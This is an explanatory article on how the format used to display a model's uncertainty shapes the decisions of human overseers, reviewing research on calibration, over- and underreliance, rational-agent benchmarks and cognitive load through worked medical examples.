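# How the display of uncertainty in machine predictions affects human oversight

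## Uncertain predictions, display formats and the overseer's choice

A model may predict that a tumour is benign, that a borrower will repay or that a bus will arrive in ten minutes, and many models can also estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Designers can show that estimate as a percentage, a frequency, a coloured symbol, a graph, a list of candidates or a hedged sentence. Researchers in psychology, statistics and human-computer interaction study how the display format changes what people do with the prediction.

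The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept or override a machine's prediction or action. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note that researchers and policymakers often recommend human overseers as a final safeguard against AI failures in lending, hiring and healthcare. This safeguard works only if overseers correct the machine's errors without overriding its correct predictions. An accurate display of uncertainty should help them do both.

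### One mole, nine displays

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole, and a model classifies it as benign with 72% confidence. Confidence is the model's estimated probability that its prediction is right, so the model assigns a 28% chance to cancer. Suppose the developers trained twenty versions of the model on slightly different data. Their confidence that this mole is benign averages 72%, and eighteen of the twenty fall between 55% and 86%.

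| Display format | What the doctor sees | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Benign, 72%" | The exact probability | How firm the 72% is |
| Frequency | "72 of 100 moles like this one are benign" | The exact probability and the group of cases behind it | How firm the 72% is, and what makes a mole "like this one" |
| Words | "Probably benign" | The direction and rough strength of the evidence | The number |
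| Traffic light | A yellow light beside "benign" | The broad band | Differences within the band |
| Needle gauge | A dial from 0 to 100 with the needle at 72 | The position on the whole scale | The exact figure, unless printed, and the spread, unless the needle swings |
| Interval | "55–86% likely to be benign" | The limits within which most versions fall | Where the versions cluster inside those limits |
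| Violin plot | A shape along the scale, wider where more versions fall | The whole spread | Anything the reader can count |
| Quantile dotplot | Twenty dots along the scale, three of them below 60% | The spread, in countable form | Detail finer than one dot, here 5% |
| Prediction set | "Common mole, keratosis or melanoma" | The diagnoses still in play | Which of them is likelier, and by how much |

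Words and colours are the easiest formats to read, but they lose the most information. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, recommend ordered categories for people who struggle with numbers, but warn that readers may not know where one category ends and the next begins. They cite a study in which the public took "very likely" in climate reports to mean a probability of around 60%, when the reports' writers meant more than 90%.

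Colour bands have the same problem at their boundaries. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested a display with green bars for confidence of 76% and above and yellow bars for 51% to 75%. The mole's bar, at 72%, would be yellow. It would turn green if confidence rose by four points, but would stay yellow if confidence fell by 21 points. The display also printed the percentage next to the bar, which removes the problem for anyone who reads the number.

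Some people cannot use numerical probabilities. Bhatt and colleagues describe a survey in Germany and the United States in which 20% of respondents could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of disease. They also advise designers to state both the good and the bad outcome, because people usually prefer an option described by its good outcome, even though "72% benign" and "28% malignant" carry the same information. People also tend to perceive a risk as higher when they read it as a frequency rather than a percentage.

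The interval, the violin plot and the quantile dotplot show a spread, which a single probability does not. For the mole, it is the spread of the twenty versions' estimates. For a bus forecast, it would be the spread of possible arrival times, though the graphs would look much the same. Intervals are the most common of the three, and *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites many studies in which people misread them. One reason is that an unlabelled "±15" could mean a standard deviation, a 95% range or something else.

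*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) describes a violin plot as a probability curve turned on its side and mirrored, so width stands for probability. Untrained readers often mistake such curves for charts of amounts. The quantile dotplot replaces the curve with dots that readers can count. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), each of twenty dots stood for a 5% chance. If three dots fall below 60%, a doctor can count them and see that 15% of the model's versions put the mole below 60%. Designers can also animate the possibilities one at a time, which takes no training to read but makes the viewer wait and keep count.

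With a prediction set, unlike the other formats, the developers fix the success rate in advance and let the length of the list vary. If they choose 90%, about nine lists in ten will contain the right diagnosis. A longer list therefore indicates more uncertainty. But the 90% is an average across all cases, and the rate may be lower for difficult moles.

### Whether the 72% is right, and where the doubt comes from

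A well-designed display can still mislead overseers if the confidence figure it shows is inaccurate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. Testing this takes many cases, because a single mole is either benign or not and can't show whether 72% was the right figure. If the model classifies 100 moles as benign with 72% confidence and about 72 of them are benign, it is calibrated at that level. If only 58 are benign, it is overconfident, and if 90 are, it is underconfident.

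Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 540 right, then makes 400 at 70% confidence and gets 240 right. The gaps are 0 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

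Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 72% of the moles at a clinic are benign, a model that prints "72% benign" for every mole is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing about any particular one. Poor calibration still does harm, however. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a system that refers a case to a doctor whenever the estimated chance of error exceeds 5%. An underconfident system would waste the doctor's time on correct predictions, while an overconfident one would let wrong diagnoses through without review.

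Even a calibrated 72% can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome or noise in the data. Some benign moles and some melanomas look alike in a photograph, and training the model on more photographs would not help it tell them apart. A biopsy might, because it provides better evidence. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in what the model has learned. If the training data included few young patients, the model has little basis for judging a twenty-year-old's mole, and more photographs of young patients would help.

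Developers train several versions of a model to help distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. Twenty versions that all give a probability of about 72% suggest that a mole is hard to read, whereas estimates scattered between 40% and 95% suggest that it is unlike those in the training data. A dotplot of the versions' estimates shows this difference, but a single percentage does not. The doctor might reasonably order a biopsy for an ambiguous mole and consult a colleague with more experience of young patients about an unfamiliar one. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues found little evidence on whether people use the distinction this way.

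### Accepting, checking, overriding and escalating

The doctor can accept the prediction and send the patient home. She can check it before deciding, by examining the mole under magnification or ordering a biopsy. She can override it and treat the mole as suspicious. Or she can escalate the case to a dermatologist. Some systems escalate automatically when uncertainty passes a threshold, withholding the prediction and referring the case to a person. Engineers call this a reject option. The best choice depends on how much harm each possible error would do, as well as on the 72%.

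Experiments usually offer overseers fewer choices than they have in practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that the field's measures are mostly designed for a choice between accepting and rejecting advice. Checking and escalating get less attention, though they make up much of oversight in a clinic.

The doctor's trust in the system is also distinct from her reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance means acting on the system's predictions. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow a system she distrusts, and one who trusts it may still insist on a biopsy because a missed melanoma can kill. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A display can also change trust in an unhelpful way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, cite earlier work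 in which showing high uncertainty lowered people's trust even when the system was behaving correctly. Asking people about their trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing their decisions.

Overreliance is following a machine's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. A doctor who reads the prediction "benign" and never looks closely at the mole shows automation bias even if the prediction is right, but she overrelies only if the mole is malignant.

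The same people can follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the decisions of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. Each judged 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in five of them. On those five, average accuracy fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. Yet when participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they took the advice only 10% of the time on average. Telling them to trust the machine more, or less, would have reduced one of these errors and increased the other.

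### Measuring reliance

Liu could separate the two faults because participants answered before they saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this two-step procedure. It is less realistic, since many real decisions include no independent first answer, and people who have committed to one may cling to it.

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the machine's. It doesn't require recording the person's answer before they see the machine's, but it includes cases in which the person would have reached the same conclusion alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases provide no information about reliance. Many researchers therefore measure how often people switch to the machine's answer after initially disagreeing with it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023)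 divide the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements. When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, the equivalent measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's.

A measure of switching still counts good and bad advice together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) separates them by measuring how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it and it was wrong. A doctor who always ignored the AI would get a perfect score of zero, so a second measure is needed: the share of disagreements in which the AI was right and the person refused to switch. Studies often omit this second measure. In the same review of 22 studies, thirteen reported a measure of overreliance and eight a measure of underreliance.

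Sixteen studies reported accuracy, the share of final decisions that were correct. Accuracy is what patients care about, but it depends on both the quality of the machine and the quality of the oversight. For example, suppose that three doctors each review the same 100 predictions, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, and that there are only two possible answers.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides |
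|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right (70 cases)** | Correct decision: A 70, B 40, C 70 | Underreliance: A 0, B 30, C 0 |
| **Machine is wrong (30 cases)** | Overreliance: A 0, B 30, C 30 | Correct decision: A 30, B 0, C 0 |

A machine is correct in 70 of 100 cases. Doctors A and B each agree with it 70 times, but A makes 100 correct decisions and B makes 40. Schoeffer and colleagues use these two extremes to show how little we can learn from an agreement rate. Doctor C agrees every time and makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as the machine would have made alone.

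If a fourth doctor cannot tell the machine's errors from its successes and accepts 70% of its predictions at random, her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If a display makes her accept 90%, still at random, her expected accuracy rises to 66%. An experimenter would record an improvement, even though she is no better at spotting errors.

In an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, 201 people recruited online identified plants and animals with the help of an AI's suggested labels. Those who also saw the probabilities got 57% right, compared with 52% for those who did not. Always choosing the AI's top suggestion would have scored 59%. The display helped, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show whether people chose more carefully or just followed the top suggestion more often.

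Counting errors of overreliance can also mislead. The doctor who accepts 90% of predictions at random makes 34 errors on average, 27 by accepting wrong predictions and seven by overriding right ones. By that count her problem is overreliance, yet her accuracy would rise to 70% if she accepted every prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find this contradiction in published research and attribute it to judging reliance by how each case turned out. A doctor who accepts a calibrated 95% prediction may be acting sensibly even in the one case in twenty when it is wrong.

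Another proposal is to measure how often a person sides with the machine when the two disagree, and to compare that with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. Any shortfall then splits into a loss from accepting too many or too few predictions and a loss from accepting the wrong ones. If a machine is right in 70 of 100 cases, a doctor who overrides it ten times, always when it is wrong, would score 80%. A doctor who picks the ten overrides at random would score 66% on average. Both accept 90% of the predictions, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the second doctor's failure to tell good predictions from bad.

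## What a rational overseer would do with each format

In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, given everything the agent knows. Few busy doctors reason this way, but the rational agent's result is the best that anyone could get from a display, so researchers can measure how far people fall short of it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an overseer loses c by checking a prediction, L by accepting a wrong one, and nothing by accepting a correct one. If the prediction is right with probability p, the expected loss from accepting it is (1 − p)L. The overseer should accept when this is less than c, which means when p is above 1 − c/L. If c is 1 and L is 5, the threshold is 0.8.

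The threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a check. The mole with 72% confidence falls below the 80% threshold, so the doctor should check it. If she thinks missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as doing a biopsy, her threshold is 99%, and she should check almost every mole. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks caught only four in five errors, the threshold would fall from 80% to 75%, because each check would achieve less.

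Now suppose that a model makes predictions at four levels of confidence, all equally common and all calibrated.

| Confidence | Average cost of accepting | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 1 | Accept |
| 85% | 0.75 | 1 | Accept |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1 | Check |
| 55% | 2.25 | 1 | Check |

Without a display, the overseer has to treat every prediction alike. Her average loss per prediction is 1.125 if she accepts them all and 1.00 if she checks them all, so she checks them all. If she sees the percentage, she accepts the top two kinds and checks the others, which lowers her average loss by 0.25, to 0.75.

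A light that is green from 90% and yellow below helps the overseer less than the number does. She accepts the green predictions. The yellow ones are right 72% of the time on average, so she checks them all, including the 85% predictions that she would have accepted if she had seen the number. Her average loss is 0.8125, and the light gives her three quarters of the benefit of the number.

A light that turned green at 80% would have kept all of that benefit, but only for this overseer. If a mistake were ten times as bad as a check, instead of five times, the light would have to turn green at 90% to keep the full benefit. A light that turned green at 80% would be worthless, because its green predictions are right 90% of the time on average, and accepting them would be exactly as bad as checking them. Designers who choose a colour boundary are in effect deciding how bad a mistake is, a judgement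 that a percentage leaves to the overseer.

A percentage, a frequency and a gauge with a printed figure all give the same p, so a rational overseer would make the same decisions with any of them. With "probably benign" or a colour band with no printed boundary, she would have to learn from experience how often such predictions are right. If she already had a calibrated average of the twenty model versions' estimates, seeing them in an interval or dotplot would not change her choice between accepting and checking, because the expected loss depends only on p. The spread could still help her choose between a biopsy and a colleague's opinion. With a prediction set, she would need to know how often sets of each size contain the right answer.

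If two formats carry the same information and people decide differently with them, the difference must come from how people read or use the display. A comparison between a percentage and a coloured light is harder to interpret because the two carry different information. An overseer who sees the light and accepts only green predictions has an average loss of 0.8125, and so does one who sees the percentages and accepts only predictions at 95%. Yet the first has made the best use of the light, while the second has wasted a quarter of the percentages' value.

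### The rational-agent benchmark

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this reasoning to score experiments. Its rational baseline is what a rational agent would earn without the display, knowing only how common each outcome is. The rational benchmark is what the same agent would earn with the display. The difference, called the value of information, is the most the display can add.

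They illustrate this with a decision about whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, so the chance of freezing is about 0.6%, 5%, 11% or 16%. Salting needlessly loses 10 points and failing to salt before a freeze loses 100, so salting is the better choice once the chance of freezing passes about 9%. An agent who knows only the average chance, 8%, never salts and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. An agent who sees the standard deviation salts when it is 4 or 5 degrees and loses an average of 5.69. A display of only the expected temperature would show 5°C every night, so an agent using it would miss the entire 2.27-point gain from seeing the standard deviation.

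That is information loss, and it occurs before anyone looks at the display. Wu and colleagues divide the remaining shortfall into belief loss, which arises when people fail to tell different cases apart, and optimisation loss, which arises when they can tell the cases apart but act on them badly. To separate the two, the researchers ask people for probabilities and then replace each answer with how often the predictions given that answer were right. If the predictions that a doctor rates at 60% turn out to be right 95% of the time, they treat her "60%" as 95%.

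For example, a doctor might rate the four kinds of prediction in the table at 60%, 50%, 40% and 20%. All of these are below her threshold of 80%, so she checks everything and gains nothing from the display. Her ratings still separate the four kinds perfectly, so her loss is all optimisation loss. A colleague who rates every prediction at 78% also checks everything, but his loss is all belief loss. A clearer graph might help him, whereas the first doctor needs help turning her impressions into decisions. Researchers who recorded only the doctors' choices could not distinguish these two problems.

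Some published results look different under this method. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, participants decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player than without. Their estimates, taken literally, implied worse decisions than the ones they made. Wu and colleagues corrected for what the estimates meant in practice and found that participants had picked up much of the information in the graphs. Belief loss was lowest with quantile dotplots and highest with animated displays, perhaps because people stopped watching the animations too soon.

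A strong result can also look ordinary when compared with the baseline. Fernandes and colleagues ran an experiment in which people used arrival forecasts to decide when to go to a bus stop. They reported that with a 50-dot plot, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible score. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the forecasts and always went at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the best possible score. Text displays lost only about 1% to 7% of the value of information, so any larger gap between text and graphs would have to come from how people used the displays.

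Guo and colleagues apply the same method to reliance, distinguishing reliance loss (accepting too often or too rarely) from discrimination loss (accepting the wrong cases). They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

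The size of that loss is uncertain because almost every case in the data was unique. A benchmark fitted to unique cases partly encodes the answers, so it sets a standard nobody could reach. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

In a reanalysed experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that a rational agent would have gained almost nothing from their answers. No display could therefore have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

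### Experiments in which no answer can be wrong

These calculations require known losses and probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that participants need to know them too, because an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives them enough information to work out the best decision. Otherwise they have to guess what the experimenters want. Suppose a participant sees a confidence of 85% and does not know how large the loss from a mistake is. Accepting the prediction is right if that loss is five times the loss from a check, and wrong if it is ten times, so neither choice counts as an error.

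One of their examples is an imaginary study of people who book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate and show its confidence in each prediction, but do not say how often flights are late or whether the confidence figure accounts for which outcome the AI predicted. A figure of 80% could be an average of 90% for flights that the AI expects to be on time and 60% for those it expects to be late. This objection would not apply to a figure accurate for each flight, but developers can usually check calibration only across groups of predictions.

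Hullman and colleagues coded 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The task had a right answer in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

This count of ten depends on the criteria, as their coding table shows. Four of the other studies reported too little detail to judge, so a generous reader could raise the number to 14. A strict reader would lower it, because two of the ten paid participants the same whatever they answered, which gave a rational participant no reason to prefer one answer to another. Only four of the 39 studies gave enough information in every condition and also judged answers by the rule that determined payment, and one of those four paid a flat rate. The count therefore ranges from 3 to 14 out of 39, so most studies fail even on the generous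 reading. The coding is also uncertain, because two of the authors divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones.

The other experiments still have some use despite this argument. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can show that a display changed people's accuracy, though not that either group decided badly. Some mistakes can also be identified without knowing how serious their consequences are. For example, a person who accepts a prediction shown as "72 of 100" but checks an identical one shown as "72%" is being inconsistent.

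Telling participants the costs can also make an experiment less like the job it is meant to represent. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (Kale, 2025) suggests that doctors who read medical images probably weigh the stakes case by case, according to their professional ethics. Most studies with well-defined costs impose them through instructions and payments, without asking what people care about. The bus experiment is an exception, because it began with a survey of passengers' preferences. A format that helps people with a threshold of 80% may not help people with a threshold of 99%, so a laboratory ranking of formats may not hold in a clinic.

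### Calibrated confidence and the overseer's own information

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows only what the display shows about a case, but a real doctor has also examined the patient and taken a history. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore focuses on the joint value of the machine's information and the person's own. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much an AI could add to the information already reflected in people's decisions, and finds that people improve more with an AI that has more to add.

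But an overseer may be unable to combine the machine's confidence with their own well, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for overseers who follow a rule that seems like a minimal requirement of rationality: if they would accept a prediction, they would also accept it if either they or the machine were more confident.

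Their proof includes a small constructed example with six equally common kinds of case. The table below applies it to the doctor's case, with figures chosen to suit a threshold of 80%. Each cell gives the share of moles that are benign.

| Doctor's own confidence that the mole is benign | AI confidence 70% | AI confidence 75% | AI confidence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | No cases | No cases |
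| Medium | 60% | 90% | No cases |
| High | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the moles it rates at 70%, 60%, 60% and 90% are benign in the three rows, which averages 70%. The doctor's impressions are also informative, since 60% of moles are benign when her confidence is low, 75% when it is medium and 80% when it is high.

The best policy is to accept in the three cells marked 90% and check in the others, for an average loss of 0.75. Under this policy, a highly confident doctor must accept when the AI's confidence is 70% and check when it rises to 75%. If she sticks to the simple rule, her average loss is at least about 0.92, which she could match by ignoring her own impression and accepting only when the AI's confidence is 90%. Checking everything would give an average loss of 1.00, so the simple rule achieves only about a third of the possible reduction.

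The 75% is misleading because calibration averages over all the moles with the same AI confidence, whatever the doctor thinks of them. Changing the display format would not help, because a frequency or a dotplot would show the same 75%. The proof shows that such situations can exist, but not how common they are.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement called human-alignment, which means that the chance that the mole is benign should never fall when either the doctor's or the AI's confidence rises. If this holds, some policy that follows the simple rule is the best one. Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the table, the AI would then show either 60% or 90%, and the doctor could go back to her 80% threshold. The system would have to record her confidence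 before showing its own, and the developers would need enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

The evidence that alignment matters in practice is mixed. In the same paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People's confidence rose with the AI's, whatever they had thought beforehand, which fits the simple rule. People using the AI outperformed the AI alone only when identifying cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

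*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

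That gap probably overstates the effect of alignment. Biasing the cards also changed how misleading people's own evidence was, and the best score theoretically possible was almost the same in every group. A cleaner comparison kept the biased cards and recalibrated the AI to the participants' confidence. This raised the rate of best guesses by only about two points. The recalibration removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough one might do better.

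Alignment may also make good decisions easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an overseer who learns from experience when to accept. If she has three levels of confidence and the AI can show 100 different percentages, she has 300 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, she needs to learn only three cut-offs on the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own.

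Regret is the total loss during learning from decisions that fall short of the best policy. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(HBT). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(HT log T), however many levels the AI uses. In tests on data from two earlier experiments, assuming perfect alignment could still reduce regret when the data only roughly fitted the assumption. But the learner in these tests was an algorithm that received the right answer after every decision, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never find out whether the mole was benign.

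## Fast and slow reasoning and cognitive load as explanations

Unlike a rational agent, people need time and effort to read a display. They lose track of numbers and often settle for the first answer that comes to mind. These limits could explain why two formats with the same information lead to different decisions. Researchers who study displays often use dual-process theory, which holds that people reason in two ways, one fast and one slow.

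### Two kinds of reasoning

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the theory in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he called fast reasoning System 1 and slow reasoning System 2. A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley, in *Evaluating Visualization Decision-Making with Cognitive Models*, cite Kahneman's report that more than half of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT get it wrong.

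*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines fast and slow reasoning by their use of working memory, not by their speed. Working memory is the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Slow reasoning depends on it and allows people to think hypothetically. A doctor reasons slowly when she works out what else she would expect to see if a mole were malignant. Fast reasoning needs little working memory and starts automatically when something triggers it. It includes skills people have practised until they no longer have to think about them, such as an experienced dermatologist's recognition of a typical melanoma.

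Both fast and slow reasoning can lead to right or wrong answers. Evans and Stanovich expect fast reasoning to do well in "benign" environments, where people have learned reliable cues through practice, and badly in "hostile" ones, where the cues are poor or someone has arranged them to exploit quick judgements. By this standard, a doctor who has used a calibrated green light for years is working in a benign environment. If an update made the model overconfident, the light would become unreliable and the environment hostile.

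Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich think that the fast answer stands unless slow reasoning intervenes, a view called default-interventionism. Others, such as Steven Sloman, think that both kinds of reasoning run in parallel and compete. On the default-interventionist view, whether people think again depends partly on how right their first answer feels. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who were confident in their first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. A doctor who reads "Benign, 95%" may feel sure enough to stop there, which would produce automation bias.

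Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from logic problems. Participants judged whether this argument was valid: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, yet 71% of participants accepted the argument as valid. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. When other experimenters imposed a time limit or a second task, people relied even more on whether they believed the conclusion. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had only made the problems harder, people would have guessed at random.

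### From the display to the decision

Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with visualizations*, combined dual-process theory with psychologist Steven Pinker's earlier model of how people understand graphs. In their model, colours, edges and foreground shapes first draw the eye, before the viewer decides what to look for. In one experiment they review, icons showed the number of accidents with standard and improved tyres, while text gave the number of drivers, five million. People who saw the icons were willing to pay $125 more for the improved tyres than people who read the same information as text. Those who saw the icons seem to have compared them and overlooked the total of five million drivers, which meant that the difference in risk was tiny.

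The viewer then matches what she sees to a schema, her remembered knowledge of how that kind of graph works. On most graphs, for example, higher means more. If a designer inverts the vertical axis, viewers who apply the usual schema will read a rise as a fall until they notice the labels.

When a person reads a graph, features of the display first capture her attention automatically. She then searches the graph for the answer to a question she has in mind, such as whether a risk is above some limit. If the graph does not show the answer directly, she has to transform what she sees, perhaps by adding two values or imagining a line between them. Finally, she makes a decision. She can use working memory at any stage except the first.

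Padilla and colleagues illustrate the model with a graph of two bars, 2.4 and 1.9 units high. The viewer has to decide whether their average is closer to 2 or to 2.2. A fast viewer sees that the midpoint is near the 2 printed on the axis and answers 2. A slow viewer reads both heights, calculates an average of 2.15, and correctly answers 2.2.

### One forecast as an interval and as a dotplot

Suppose a model predicts the level of a drug in a patient's blood after a proposed dose. Its best estimate is 16 milligrams per litre, and the possible levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Levels above 19 are harmful. If missing a harmful level is five times as bad as doing a blood test, the doctor should order a test when the chance of harm is above 20%. Here the chance is about 16%, so she should accept the prediction without a test.

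Suppose the display shows a clinician a 95% interval, from 10 to 22. The two ends and the line between them draw her attention. She may treat all levels inside the interval as equally likely, see that a quarter of it lies above 19, and order an unnecessary test. Padilla and colleagues describe a similar tendency, which they call containment, to treat values inside a boundary as more alike than values on either side of it. Or she may think 10 and 22 are the lowest and highest levels the patient will reach that day. Readers of temperature forecasts have made this mistake even with a key that explained the interval.

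To get the right answer from the interval, she has to recall that a 95% interval spans about four standard deviations and divide its width of 12 by four to get 3. She then has to notice that 19 is one standard deviation above 16, recall that about 16% of a bell curve lies above that point, and compare 16% with 20%.

Now suppose she sees a quantile dotplot, with twenty dots piled around 16 and three of them above 19. She can count the three, get 15% and accept. Even if she mistakes the dots for twenty previous patients, she will reach the same decision. But she could go wrong by looking only at the tallest pile, which would lead her to accept even if six dots were above 19. A lone dot far to the right might also alarm her, much as a single forecast track through a location raises people's estimates of hurricane damage there.

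### Working memory and cognitive load

According to research that Bancilhon and colleagues cite, information in working memory starts to fade after about five to ten seconds. People also differ in how much they can hold. In an experiment by Gerald Lohse, people used profit charts to divide a budget between regions. People with small and large working memory capacities did equally well with three regions, but those with larger capacities did better with nine.

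Cognitive load is the demand that an activity places on working memory. Part of it comes from the task and part from the display, a distinction similar to the one educational psychologists make between intrinsic and extraneous load. In the drug example, the doctor has to compare the risk with her limit of 20% whichever display she sees, but with the interval she also has to calculate the risk. Researchers can measure the load from a display by changing the format while keeping the question the same, and the load from a task by making the question harder while keeping the format the same.

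Cognitive fit is the match between a display and the question it is used to answer. Padilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked at network diagrams and chose which two points to remove to break up the network. People with less working memory capacity were slower than others when the layout hid the best-connected points, but not when it made those points obvious.

A display that adds little cognitive load may still leave out information, as a green light does. With any display, the clinician still has to weigh the prediction against the patient's history, but a display that is easy to read may leave more working memory for doing so.

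### Predictions that could fail

Researchers can measure cognitive load by giving people a second task that uses working memory and seeing how much worse they do on the first. The table lists some predictions of the theory, and results that would count against them.

| What researchers vary | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A second task | Accuracy falls more with the interval than with the dotplot | Accuracy falls equally, among people who can read both formats |
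| The kind of second task | Counting backwards disrupts calculations with printed numbers most, and remembering arrow directions disrupts graph reading most | Each task disrupts both equally |
| Time | Correct answers take longer with the interval, and extra time narrows the gap in accuracy between formats | Correct answers are equally fast, or the gap persists |
| The question | Graphs are better for comparing patterns, and numbers for exact values | The same format is better for both |
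| Working memory capacity | People with less capacity do worse mainly with displays that fit the question poorly | They do equally badly with every display |

If a second task makes no difference, the display may be so easy to read that people have working memory to spare, or people may be misreading it so quickly that there is no slow reasoning to disrupt. Researchers therefore have to check first that people can read the format correctly without the second task.

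The prediction about time is also hard to disprove. Padilla and colleagues use the term "visual-spatial biases" for errors that come directly from how a display is drawn, and they suspect that some are very hard to correct by thinking. A supporter of the theory can therefore credit slow reasoning if extra time removes an error, and call the error a visual-spatial bias if it persists. The test is fair only if researchers decide in advance which errors they expect extra time to fix.

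The theory also allows for numbers to work better than graphs. If a doctor needs to know whether a model's confidence is above 80%, she can compare a printed "72%" with that threshold directly, whereas with a gauge that has no printed figure she must also read a scale. In the drug example, the dotplot should work better than the interval because the question is about the part of the distribution above 19. But if the designers knew that limit, they could print "16% chance of a harmful level", which would be even easier to use. The case for a graph is therefore strongest when designers don't know the overseer's question in advance, or when she has several questions.

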